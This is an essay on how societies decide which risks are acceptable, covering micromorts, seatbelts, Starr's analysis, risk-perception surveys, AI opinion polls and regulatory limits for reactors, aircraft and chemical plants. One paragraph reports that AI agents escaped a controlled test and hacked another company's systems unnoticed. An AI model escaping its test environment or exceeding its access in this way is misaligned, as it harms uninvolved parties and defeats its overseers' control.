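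The researchers also told the first group that the risk was too small to make belts necessary, and the second that it was high enough to make them important. The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the figures and how much from being told what to conclude. It also measured what people expected to do, and Slovic and colleagues warned that these intentions might not last after many more safe trips. If they didn't, the researchers wrote, strictly enforced laws or devices such as air bags might be the only way to protect most motorists.

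Measuring the risk over a lifetime of driving also doesn't change whether a seatbelt is worth the trouble, because over 40,000 trips the driver gets 40,000 times the protection but has to fasten the belt 40,000 times. The lifetime figure is still useful because people tend to round a tiny risk down to zero, and they are less likely to do that with 1 in 100.

With the modern figures, 40,000 unbelted 10-mile trips add about 1,400 micromorts, the same risk as 165 glides or three and a half years of British hang gliding. Public safety officials have to consider a whole population making such trips. *Seat belts*, a page from the insurer-funded American road safety institute IIHS, cites an NHTSA estimate that belts saved 457,578 lives between 1968 and 2019. Slovic and colleagues thought the motorist and the official could each be partly right, since the motorist was considering a single trip and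 the official all of them.

### Why the smaller risk brings the fine

Governments care about seatbelts because people make so many car trips, but that doesn't explain why they leave hang gliders alone, since a year of gliding is still far more dangerous than a year of driving without a belt. Choice doesn't explain it either, because the pilot and the unbelted driver both choose their risk.

Putting a price on the risk makes the difference clearer. In 2011 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $6.2 million, which is $6.20 per micromort. At that price, wearing a belt for a 10-mile trip is worth about 22 cents. If fastening it takes five seconds, a driver would have to value their time at about $160 an hour to be better off without it. This calculation leaves out the discomfort of wearing a belt, but also the injuries it prevents.

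At the same price, the risk of a hang-gliding flight comes to about $53. Many people would pay that for an afternoon in the air, and a pilot can eliminate the risk only by not flying. A driver who doesn't wear a seatbelt gains almost nothing from the extra risk and could avoid it while still making the trip. HSE's ALARP test relies on similar reasoning.

If this explanation is right, hang-glider pilots should also have to take precautions that burden them little, and they do. Feletti and colleagues report that helmets are mandatory in the sport and that the British association's insurance is valid only for pilots who wear one. They suggest this may be why concussion made up 5.2% of hang-gliding injuries in their data, compared with 11.5% in a 1978 study. They add that this approach has a limit, because some safety measures make an extreme sport less thrilling, and the thrill is part of why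 people do it.

Riding unbelted also puts a burden on other people. In a crash, an unbelted passenger can be thrown into the person in front, and the public or other insurance customers often pay part of the hospital bill. Hang-glider pilots also need rescue and treatment when they are injured, but there are only a few thousand of them. Nearly everyone travels by car, so the total burden from unbelted travel is much larger.

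Some critics argue that people drive more recklessly when seatbelts make them feel safer. If so, belts might protect drivers but put pedestrians at greater risk. In *Seat Belt Usage and Compensating Behavior*, Schneier describes this theory and points to a study of belt laws across all US jurisdictions whose data, he says, contradict it.

Belt rules have exceptions, and these don't closely follow the size of the risk either. New Hampshire has no belt law for adults, although crashes are as dangerous there as in neighboring states. British law exempts drivers while they are reversing, when a crash is likely to be slow, but it also exempts taxi drivers who are carrying or looking for passengers, even though they face the same traffic as everyone else. City buses usually have no passenger belts and let people stand. Buses are heavy and often slow, so belts would probably prevent fewer deaths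 per trip than in cars, and if every passenger had to wear one, nobody could stand and each bus would carry fewer people.

### What people think is dangerous

Perhaps people accept large risks and punish small ones because they don't know which risks are large. Keage and Loetscher's study gives this some support. In 2015 they recruited 302 people online and analysed the answers of 284, excluding those who gave nearly the same answer every time. Participants placed 20 activities on a line from "very low risk of death" to "very high risk of death".

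They generally rated the deadlier activities as more dangerous, but greatly underestimated the differences. On average, they rated a general anaesthetic as four times as risky as a 27-mile walk, when it was ten times as risky according to the researchers' figures. They rated climbing Mount Everest as about nine times as risky as the walk, when it was actually 12,000 times as risky.

The Everest result partly reflects the design of the study. The line was only 800 pixels long, so nobody could have shown a ratio of 12,000 without placing the walk at zero. Some participants also seem to have misread the activities. For example, 14% said they had done commercial fishing, and the researchers suspect that many of them had only gone fishing.

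People who had done an activity rated it as less deadly, and this experience predicted ratings more strongly than the actual danger or anything else in the analysis. Perhaps surviving something makes it seem safe, or people who think an activity is dangerous avoid it. In SHGC's *Is it Safe?*, an essay on a hang-gliding club's website, a pilot worries about the first possibility. Pilots often complain that outsiders don't understand how safe the sport is, and he asks, "What if they're right and we're wrong?" He points out that hang gliding killed an average of 31 people a year between 1974 and 1979, and about ten a year from 1982. He adds that most pilots with 20 years in the sport have lost several friends.

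Ignorance probably distorts many judgements about risk, but it can't explain the whole difference in how people judge hang gliding and driving without a seatbelt. Keage and Loetscher asked how deadly the activities were, not whether they were acceptable. Someone who knows every figure in this section could still let the pilot fly and fine the driver, because only the pilot gets something worthwhile for the risk.

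The same reasoning applies to the one micromort of risk that people run on an average day. *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, which discusses how much risk counts as minimal in research, argues that daily risks are acceptable because they are part of a reasonable trade between safety and a meaningful life. On that view, a risk of half a micromort a day that benefits no one would not be acceptable just because it was smaller than the average daily risk.

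Suppose somebody invented a free device that made hang gliding as safe as driving without making it less enjoyable. A pilot who refused to use it would run the same risk that pilots run today, about 8.6 micromorts per flight. Other pilots would probably think him foolish, and their association might well refuse to insure him. The risk would no longer be acceptable, because he could now avoid it and still fly.

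## Choice, control and who bears the harm

Hang-glider pilots and unbelted drivers choose their risk, but a child who lives next to a chemical plant does not, and most people would want the plant to meet a stricter limit for that reason. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to work out how much stricter such limits should be.

### Starr's factor of a thousand

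Starr used accident records to infer what risks people would accept, instead of asking them. He assumed that a society that has lived with a technology for decades has found, by trial and error, a balance of risk and benefit it can tolerate. This method is called revealed preferences.

He measured each activity's risk in deaths per hour of exposure and its benefit in dollars per person per year. For voluntary activities, such as skiing, he used what people spent on them as the benefit, and for involuntary ones he estimated how much they added to people's income. For example, he estimated how much smaller the US economy would be without electricity and put the benefit at about $1,000 per person.

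When Starr plotted risk against benefit, the voluntary activities seemed to follow one line and the involuntary ones another. On both, the risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit:

risk ≈ k × benefit³

Starr's analysis implied that people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that, for the same benefit, the public will accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He called his analysis exploratory and said he was describing the trade-offs society had made, not recommending them.

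Many people who cited Starr dropped these qualifications. Otway and Cohen (1975) worried that his formulas were turning into "quasi-laws" of human behaviour. *Revealed Preferences* repeated the analysis with his own data. In the best fit for voluntary activities, risk was proportional to benefit to the power of 1.8, not 3. The involuntary line was based on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had given natural hazards no benefit figure, so their place on the graph was arbitrary. Without natural hazards, the other three points gave a power of about 6.

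With these exponents, the ratio of acceptable voluntary risk to acceptable involuntary risk depends on the benefit. Suppose people accept 1,000 times as much voluntary risk as involuntary risk when an activity is worth $200 a year. At $400, they would accept only about 54 times as much, and at a little over $1,000 they would accept the same amount of each. That conclusion isn't credible either, and Otway and Cohen didn't propose it. They fitted the curves only to test Starr's cubic rule, and warned that with so few data points, moving one could change the result completely.

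The position of electric power on Starr's plot depends heavily on how its benefit is estimated. Starr put the benefit at $1,000, his estimate of what the economy would lose without electricity. Otway and Cohen pointed out that the whole output of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries came to only about $100 per person. They didn't claim that either figure was right, but under a cubic rule, a tenfold error in the benefit has the same effect as a thousandfold error in the risk. If the benefit was $100, electricity would have been on Starr's voluntary line, and there would have been no gap between chosen and imposed risk for that technology.

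Starr's other evidence for the cubic rule came from miners, whose accident rates rose with about the third power of their wages. Otway and Cohen objected that miners would be paid for their work even if it carried no danger. When they subtracted $2.00 an hour, the average pay for basic services in coal mining, the remaining wage rose roughly in proportion to the risk. Larger coal mines also generally paid more than smaller ones, despite having lower accident rates.

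Starr's approach would have had problems even with better data. Accident records show the risks people ran, but people make decisions based on the risks they think they are running, often with poor information. They may also put up with a danger because they can't afford to avoid it. Finally, Starr had to assume that past preferences would last, although technology itself changes what people want.

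Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the possibility of avoiding exposure "play an important part" in whether people accept a risk, and rejected only the attempt to put a number on that effect. Anyone who sets a limit for an imposed risk by dividing a voluntary one by 1,000 is therefore relying on a figure that a reanalysis of the same data did not support.

### Asking people directly

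In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people directly for their judgements of 30 activities and technologies, ranging from skiing and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and their spouses.

Some participants rated how much each item benefited society, and others rated its risk of death. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and an item that seemed twice as beneficial or risky a 20. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable, could be higher or should be lower, and by what factor. The acceptable level was the perceived risk divided by that factor.

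Participants also rated each item on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- how soon death or injury follows
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well scientists know it
- how far personal skill or care can prevent harm
- how new the risk is
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread
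- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the pattern, and found two. The first, later called "unknown risk", mostly combined ratings of how new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood a risk was. The second, later called "dread risk", combined ratings of fatal consequences, dread and the potential for catastrophe.

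Participants thought half of the risks should be lower. The levels of risk they considered acceptable rose somewhat with the benefit, as Starr had supposed, but the correlations were weak (0.42 in one group and 0.31 in the other).

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the survey online in August 2013. It paid 83 people from across the United States $3 each and kept the answers of 75, after excluding those who clearly weren't reading the instructions. The table shows average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, for four of the 30 items.

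| Item | Involuntary | Controllable | Kills many at once | Dreaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain climbing | 1.6 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.9 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Commercial aviation shows that choice and control are different. People thought passengers took the risk of flying more or less voluntarily but could do little to avoid harm once on board. They also rated aviation and motor vehicles towards the voluntary end of the scale, whereas Starr had counted both as involuntary. If he had reclassified them as voluntary, only electric power and natural hazards would have remained on his involuntary line.

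The order of the 30 items had barely changed since 1978. The correlation between the two sets of rankings was 0.91 for perceived benefit and 0.83 for perceived risk. The ratings again reduced to two factors, dread and unknown risk. Dread accounted for 37% of the variation, up from 21%, while unknown risk fell from 59% to 47%. Control and voluntariness, which had been associated mainly with unknown risk in 1978, were now strongly associated with dread. People dreaded a risk more if they couldn't control it or hadn't chosen it.

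Nuclear power's position changed more than that of almost any other item. In 1978 it stood far apart from the others on both dread and unknown risk. By 2013 it was still the most dreaded, but ranked only tenth on unknown risk. People can therefore get used to a technology and still dread it.

Participants in 2013 also wanted fewer of the risks lowered, 26% compared with 50% in 1978. Some of the risks had fallen by then. The 1978 researchers also described their participants as generally liberal and environmentally minded, so that group may have been stricter. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples were too small for exact comparisons.

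The two factors accounted for 60% of the variation in how risky people thought the items were, but only 21% of the variation in how much risk they would accept. Neither dread nor benefit had a significant effect on acceptance. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, with a score of 77, yet participants on average wanted almost no reduction in that risk. Cars scored 50, but one group wanted them to be nearly eight times safer. Perhaps people accepted the danger of handguns, considered it the owner's business, or couldn't imagine a safer gun, but the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

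The more involuntary an activity was, the more beneficial people thought it. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that this is because society imposes a risk on its members when it thinks the technology is valuable. Electric power and vaccination, for instance, both got high scores for benefit. If so, people who accept an imposed risk in a survey may be doing so because they value the benefit, and they might refuse the same risk from a technology they had no use for.

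### How much AI risk the public would accept

Nobody seems to have applied the whole 1978 procedure to general-purpose AI. People would probably rate AI as new and poorly understood, and its catastrophic misuse as involuntary and hard to control as well. Those ratings would put AI near where nuclear power was in 1978. But the answers would depend on whether people had in mind, for example, a homework helper or an automated cyberattack.

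Some researchers have borrowed part of the method, asking people to rate how risky something feels. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares Germany and China, justifies this on the grounds that people can still give such ratings when nobody can easily model the probabilities and consequences. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) uses the ratings to compare academic AI experts with the general public. In judging AI's overall value, the public gave perceived risk about half as much weight as perceived benefit, while the experts gave it about a third as much. The two groups could therefore agree on every risk and benefit and still disagree about whether AI was worth having.

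*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey in which 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of flying at 1 in 30 million and says that, according to expert forecasters, current AI is 4,000 times riskier, which works out at 1 in 7,500.

The 94% is weak evidence of a limit, because respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree that AI should be as safe as an airliner. They might answer differently if told that meeting the standard would delay a useful medical tool by five years. The factor of 4,000 is even less reliable. A flight has a beginning and an end, so people can count flights and crashes, but it isn't obvious what the AI equivalent of one flight would be. The forecasters' figure is also a judgement about the future, not a count of past deaths.

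American pollsters asked about AI at least five times in September and early October 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, covered in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. When Reuters/Ipsos asked which mattered more, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead of other countries.

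In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults, few people wanted to stop AI altogether. Most thought the country needed AI to compete and expected it to help with medical and scientific discoveries. They wanted AI to continue, but more slowly, with the government and companies both responsible for managing it. HSE would call this tolerating a risk rather than accepting it.

Control and other people's behaviour came up repeatedly in the polls. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. One of them, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, told a reporter, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human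 survival, but respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

These polls measure how worried people are and how fast they want AI to develop, not the level of risk they would accept. Someone may want AI to slow down because of jobs, electricity bills or the risk of human extinction. A poll by the research firm Public First for Politico came closest to asking about an acceptable level of risk. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% of its 2,064 respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one. These groups add up to 63%, but only 48% of respondents wanted to pause development, so at least 15% saw a moderate risk or worse and didn't choose a pause. They may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, or that a pause wouldn't work. Respondents may also have meant very different things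 by "moderate".

In a better survey, researchers would describe a particular harm, its probability, who would suffer it and what those people would get in return, then ask respondents whether they would allow the risk. The researchers could vary one of these at a time. If people accepted a 1 in 10,000 risk to users but only a 1 in 1,000,000 risk to bystanders, the factor of 100 between them would be a modern counterpart to Starr's factor, at least for that harm and benefit.

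### When one person may endanger another

Even that survey would not settle whether the risk is morally acceptable, because a majority might accept a risk that falls on a minority, and that minority could have good reason to object.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others, meaning a right that other considerations can override. If the right were absolute, nobody could endanger anyone without consent, and almost all of ordinary life would be forbidden. A driver, for example, would need permission from every pedestrian and cyclist on the route, because driving slightly endangers each of them.

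Hansson needs to explain when the right not to be put at risk can be overridden. His simplest case is reciprocal risk. You may drive and put me at risk because I may drive and put you at a similar risk, and we are both better off than if neither of us could drive. You don't need my consent for each trip, because I benefit from the practice as a whole.

Reciprocity of this kind is too narrow on its own, because someone who can't drive still faces danger from other people's cars. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange different risks and benefits. The non-driver benefits from deliveries, buses and ambulances, and may impose other risks in turn. Hansson's general criterion is that a person's exposure to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

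Hansson's criterion is stricter than adding up everyone's gains and losses. Suppose a landfill saves a million households $10 a year each and does $20,000 worth of harm a year to each of 200 neighbours. Society gains $10 million a year and loses $4 million, so the landfill would pass a cost-benefit analysis. Under Hansson's criterion, the neighbours' exposure is unacceptable unless the landfill or the wider system leaves them better off overall and gives them a fair share of the gains.

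Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk: A Conceptual Proposal*, similarly proposed calling a technology's risk acceptable only if the benefits outweigh the risks for every member of society. Economists often approve a project if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Fischhoff objected that the losers may reasonably want the money, and may suspect they will lose next time too. In the landfill example, each household could pay $4, which would cover the neighbours' losses and leave the household $6 ahead.

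Fischhoff also criticised regulations that set one maximum individual risk for everybody near a plant. Such a limit ignores whether people chose the risk and whether they get anything for it. It treats a middle-aged worker who lives near the gate for the cheap housing and short commute the same as a neighbour's child whose parents couldn't afford to move when the plant arrived.

Fischhoff thought it was impossible to apply his rule by asking everyone affected, because some technologies expose the whole planet to risk and people need long interviews to form an informed opinion about a trade-off. He settled for finding out from smaller groups what most people would accept if they understood the choice. He opposed letting experts guess what the public wants, since experts disagree about that and rarely meet the public. He also thought no analysis could replace a political process, because people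 care about how a decision is made as well as what is decided.

Under both proposals, it is hard to decide what to count. If Hansson's "system" includes only the landfill, the neighbours are worse off. If it includes every road, hospital and power station they have ever used, they are far better off than they would be without it, and almost any risk imposed on them would be acceptable. The fairness requirement is supposed to prevent this, but people disagree about what is fair. A workable version would probably have to depend on whether the neighbours could keep their roads and hospitals without the landfill. If they could, those benefits don't justify making them bear the landfill's risk.

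AI companies can't use the simple version of reciprocity to justify the risks they impose. A company that releases a powerful model may expose strangers to some risk of a cyberattack or an engineered disease, but most of those strangers impose no comparable risk on the company. The justification must therefore come from benefits that reach them, such as cheaper medicine or better public services, and from a fair procedure for deciding. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to define acceptable risk for frontier AI in terms of actual harms as an unsolved problem, and includes affected members of the public among those who should help to solve it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives developers marks for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk to tolerate. At least one developer got zero because the assessors found no evidence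 that it had consulted either.

### Users and bystanders

Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, has argued that an unsafe technology can rarely make the world much worse if its failures mainly hurt the people who use it. For example, people wouldn't fly if the danger of a crash far outweighed the value of the trip, so those who do fly are better off on average, although some of them die. To make the world much worse, an unsafe technology usually has to hurt non-users, as a virus does when it escapes from a laboratory.

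In most cases, Garfinkel does not expect even these harms to non-users to last. The more dangerous a technology is, the less people want to develop or use it, and everybody has some reason to fix it. He worries more about technologies that do harm while working exactly as intended.

A reader objected that competition can overwhelm these incentives. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, accepting a higher risk of accidents for the sake of military readiness. One crashed in Greenland in 1968, without a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had good reason to want the flights stopped, but it couldn't make the bombers safer, and the United States ignored its declaration that the territory was nuclear-free.

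Garfinkel agreed that this can happen, but thought it required an unusual combination of conditions. The technology must greatly benefit each user at little personal risk, put outsiders in great danger, and become safer only slowly. Weapons of mass destruction fit this description well. He found it much harder to see how accidents with ordinary AI products could make the world permanently worse.

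We can test his distinction on two people. The first is an adult who uses an AI chatbot for advice and company. Suppose the chatbot is worth a hypothetical $100 a year to her and carries a hypothetical yearly risk of two micromorts, perhaps because it sometimes gives bad medical advice. The US Department of Transportation once valued a micromort at $6.20. At that rate, the risk costs her about $12 a year, which is less than the chatbot is worth to her. If the risk rose to 50 micromorts, it would cost her $310 and she should stop using the chatbot, and her ability to stop limits how much harm it can do her.

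That limit holds only if she knows the risk and can act on it. The studies of seatbelts and everyday dangers found that people misjudge the size of risks they run voluntarily, and if a chatbot slowly made her more isolated, there would be no clear moment for her to notice. Cigarettes show how badly the argument can fail, because they mainly kill the people who smoke them but have almost certainly made the world worse. People in the 2013 survey rated smoking as highly voluntary and its risks as well known to smokers, but they also gave it a very low score for benefit and one of the highest for risk. Smokers continue anyway, partly because nicotine is addictive and the illness comes decades later.

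A child, or an employee whose manager insists on the chatbot, is even less able to stop using it. Both are users, but they are closer to the boy beside the plant than to a hang-glider pilot, because what matters for Garfinkel's purpose is whether a user can weigh the risk and leave.

The second person is a man who has never opened a chatbot and lives in a country of 50 million people. Take Ana's invented estimate that releasing a certain model raises the yearly chance of an outbreak from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, and suppose that the outbreak would kill exactly 1,000 people in his country. The model adds 4 in 10,000 to the chance of an outbreak, and he has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being among the dead if it happens. His own extra risk is:

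4/10,000 × 1/50,000 = 8 in a billion per year, or 0.008 micromorts

This risk is about the same as HSE's figure for one passenger journey by air, and far below the woman's risk from her chatbot. At $6.20 per micromort, it would be valued at five cents a year. If only likelihood and severity mattered, he would have little reason to complain.

His position is still worse than hers in one way. She can stop using the chatbot if it becomes too dangerous, but nothing he does as a consumer will change his risk. Even if the chance of an outbreak rose a thousandfold, he would have no product to give up, and the attacker wouldn't stop for his sake. Garfinkel thought this kind of harm was the most likely to last, because the model does what the attacker wants and so no user has a reason to report a fault.

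Over the whole country the model adds an average of 0.4 deaths a year, though they would come a thousand at a time. At the department's price, the risk to the country's 50 million people comes to about $2.5 million a year. The company's earnings from the model and the benefits to the public could each be far larger. So the fact that the risk falls on bystanders isn't enough to make it intolerable. Hansson's verdict would depend on whether the man gets a fair share of those benefits, perhaps through a hospital that uses the model, and on whether the company could have cheaply prevented the extra risk by making the model refuse to help with dangerous biology.

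Bystanders have already suffered lesser harms. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems without either company noticing at first, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI had chosen to run the test and stood to learn from it, but the other company could not have avoided the attack by declining to use OpenAI's agents.

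## How aviation, nuclear power and driverless cars set their limits

Regulators of aircraft, reactors and rockets have had to put a number on how much risk a technology may impose on people who never chose it. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) wrote *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* as a guide to such decisions for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The guide compares three methods: professional judgement, historical precedent and formal analysis.

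### Three ways to choose a number

Professional judgement means that engineers decide what is safe enough, usually by following what their profession regards as good practice. They know better than anyone how often a valve fails. But they can't work out from this how many deaths a power station's electricity is worth, and they have no more authority on that question than the people who live near it.

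Historical precedent uses a risk people already live with as the limit for a new one. Starr's attempt to infer acceptable risk from accident records is one version, and all versions raise the same doubt about whether people knowingly accepted the old risk. Someone also has to choose the precedent, and a suitable one is harder to find for some technologies than for others. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), by Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, gives hydrogen filling stations as an easy case because petrol stations do nearly the same job. The report found no equally good comparison for trains carrying liquefied natural gas.

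In formal analysis, an analyst lists the options, estimates what each would cost and how many people it would kill, puts a value on every outcome, and picks the option with the best total. This forces people to state their assumptions, but it requires a price for a human life and probabilities that may not be known. The result can also change with the economy. The railroad review points out that an activity approved one year could fail the same test later, even if it had become no more dangerous.

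Few regulators seem to have used formal analysis systematically. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI examined several industries in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024, not the OECD page of the same name) and found that most regulators had copied limits from other industries or countries. The main exception was shipping, though regulators there still based their standard of acceptable risk on aviation's history. They calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships.

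Fischhoff and colleagues found none of the three methods good enough to use alone. They also argued that people accept options rather than levels of risk. A town may reasonably accept a dangerous bridge if the only alternative is a more dangerous ferry, but refuse the same bridge if a better one could be built.

### What each limit applies to

The table shows limits from three industries. The NRC figure comes from the Federal Railroad Administration review. The others come from Koessler and colleagues, who took them from regulators' documents published between 1988 and 2020.

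| Regulator's limit | What it limits | Level | Per |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | Flight-hour |
| UK nuclear, upper | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Plant, per year |
| UK nuclear, lower | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 1 million | Plant, per year |
| US nuclear | Death of an average neighbour in a reactor accident | 1 in 2 million | Year |
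| US rocket launches | Expected number of casualties among the public | 0.0001 | Launch |

Aviation seems to have by far the strictest limit, but the figure of one in a billion applies to each type of failure separately. European guidance on the equivalent rule explains where it came from. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of these were due to faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators decided that new aircraft should do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 different ways, and divided the allowance equally among them:

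1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

So the aviation limit combines historical precedent with a professional guess. If an aircraft has 100 possible failures that each only just meet the limit, and any of them would kill a passenger, then someone who spends 50 hours a year in it runs a yearly risk of 50 × 1/10,000,000, or five micromorts. The American goal for people living near a reactor is half a micromort a year, a tenth of that passenger's risk, although it looks 500 times looser than the aviation limit in the table. The aviation limit also leaves out deaths from other causes, such as pilot error.

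Under the NRC's goal, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that people generally face. The NRC translated this into 5 in 10 million per year, which implies an everyday risk of about 5 in 10,000 a year. Because the goal is a percentage, a reactor could become twice as dangerous and still meet it if everyday accidents became twice as common.

The NRC also compared nuclear power with coal, the main competing way to generate electricity at the time. In the 1983 version of its goals, the limit on risk to individuals covered people within a mile of the plant, while the limit on risk to society covered everyone within 50 miles. The NRC uses the goals mainly to decide whether all plants need a new safety requirement, not to approve or reject individual plants.

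The chance that an accident kills a neighbour is hard to calculate, so the NRC also has an objective for damage to the reactor's core, which is easier to estimate. The chance of core damage at each reactor should stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. Finland and France set a limit ten times stricter and make it binding. None of these figures limits the total risk for a country. If 100 reactors each just met the American objective, one of them would suffer core damage about once a century. Building another 100 would double that rate, even if every reactor still met the objective.

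The rocket rule limits the expected number of people killed or seriously injured, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting one person counts the same as a 1 in 1 million chance of hurting 100. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and the blast wave. It replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million to simplify licensing. The total allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but the change can make a large difference to a particular rocket. One with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the other dangers would have failed the old test but passes the new one.

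### Stricter limits for some people

Britain's HSE sets its upper limit at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. It therefore allows workers ten times as much risk, while Starr's analysis suggested a factor of 1,000. The Federal Railroad Administration review restates Starr's factor as a rule that an acceptable involuntary risk should be at least 1,000 times smaller than an acceptable voluntary one. Otway and Cohen had worried about this sort of "quasi-law" 45 years earlier. The limits proposed in the review don't depend on the rule.

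Other regulators are stricter about places where people can't easily look after themselves. In Flanders, the risk limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for a hazardous facility, 1 in a million for residential areas, and lower still for "vulnerable locations". An American standard for natural gas plants allows homes and shops in a zone around a plant but forbids schools, hospitals and jails there.

Risk limits are usually stricter for hospitals and jails because their occupants can't leave quickly. That matters for a slow leak at a plant, but Ehrhart and colleagues noted that it matters much less when a train derails, because the gas may burn before anyone can leave. They therefore recommended that a risk to anyone near the railway be accepted automatically only if it is within the strictest limit, 3 in 10 million a year. For people outside the vulnerable groups, regulators could allow a risk of up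 to 1 in 20,000 a year, but only after the operator had done what it reasonably could to reduce it.

### ALARP with prices attached

That middle range works like the middle band of HSE's scheme, where the ALARP duty applies. Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 2,000 neighbours to a risk of 20 micromorts a year, or 1 in 50,000, which is between HSE's two limits for the public. On average, the plant would kill one neighbour every 25 years.

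A second shut-off valve would halve the risk. Over the plant's remaining 25 years it would prevent half a death on average, and if preventing one death is worth £2 million, the valve is worth £1 million. (The figures are invented, and for simplicity the calculation ignores injuries and damage to property.) What the plant must do depends on the price of the valve:

- At £800,000, the valve costs less than it is worth, so the plant must fit it.
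- At £3 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The plant would probably still have to fit it, because three times the benefit may not be a gross disproportion.
- At £50 million, the cost is 50 times the benefit, and the plant can refuse.

HSE has never fixed the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but it expects a higher ratio when the risk is close to the upper limit. People could therefore disagree about the £3 million valve, but hardly about the other two.

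If the plant fits the valve, the risk falls to 10 micromorts. That is still ten times the level HSE would accept without further reductions, so the plant must keep looking for reasonable ways to lower it. A concrete wall that would remove most of the remaining risk might be too expensive today, but if it became cheap enough in ten years, the plant would have to build it then. If each neighbour had started with a risk of 150 micromorts, above the upper limit of 100, the plant would have had to bring the risk below that limit or close, whatever the valve cost.

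Koessler and colleagues report complaints that ALARP is vague, makes companies too cautious and discourages new ideas. ALARP is vague, but a single limit has a worse fault. If the limit were 100 micromorts, an operator at 99 would have no reason to spend £100 on a device that halved the risk, while one at 101 might have to spend millions to reduce its risk by two.

The American version in the railroad review is looser in one respect, because the operator has to show that reducing the risk further is not economically feasible, which could depend on how much money the operator has. Under the British test, a poor company and a rich one with identical plants would have to fit the same valves. In the American version, the regulator still makes the final decision and may refuse a risk in the middle band even after the operator has made its case.

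### Counting deaths that come together

All the calculations for the chemical plant treat 1,000 deaths in one explosion as equal to 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. Many regulators think the explosion is worse, or at least want to see it separately, so they also limit societal risk. They usually draw this limit on an F–N diagram. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. Both axes go up in factors of ten because the numbers cover a wide range.

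Suppose a gas plant can have only two kinds of accident. A leak that kills three people happens once in 10,000 years, and an explosion that kills 1,000 happens once in 500,000 years. For N = 3, both count, so F is 1/10,000 + 1/500,000, or about 1 in 9,800. For any N from 4 to 1,000, only the explosion counts, and F is 1 in 500,000. On the graph, the plant's curve starts high, drops after three deaths and then runs flat to 1,000.

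The regulator's limit is a line sloping down across the same graph. In the American standard for natural gas plants, where N is the number of deaths, the frequency is unacceptable above 0.001/N and acceptable below 0.00001/N, with an ALARP band in between. At three deaths, the upper limit is about 1 in 3,000 a year, and the plant is well below it. At 1,000 deaths, the limit is 1 in a million a year, and the plant's frequency is twice that. The plant therefore fails because of an accident that would probably never happen during its lifetime. To pass, the operator has to halve the chance of an explosion, and fitting alarms that prevent every leak wouldn't help.

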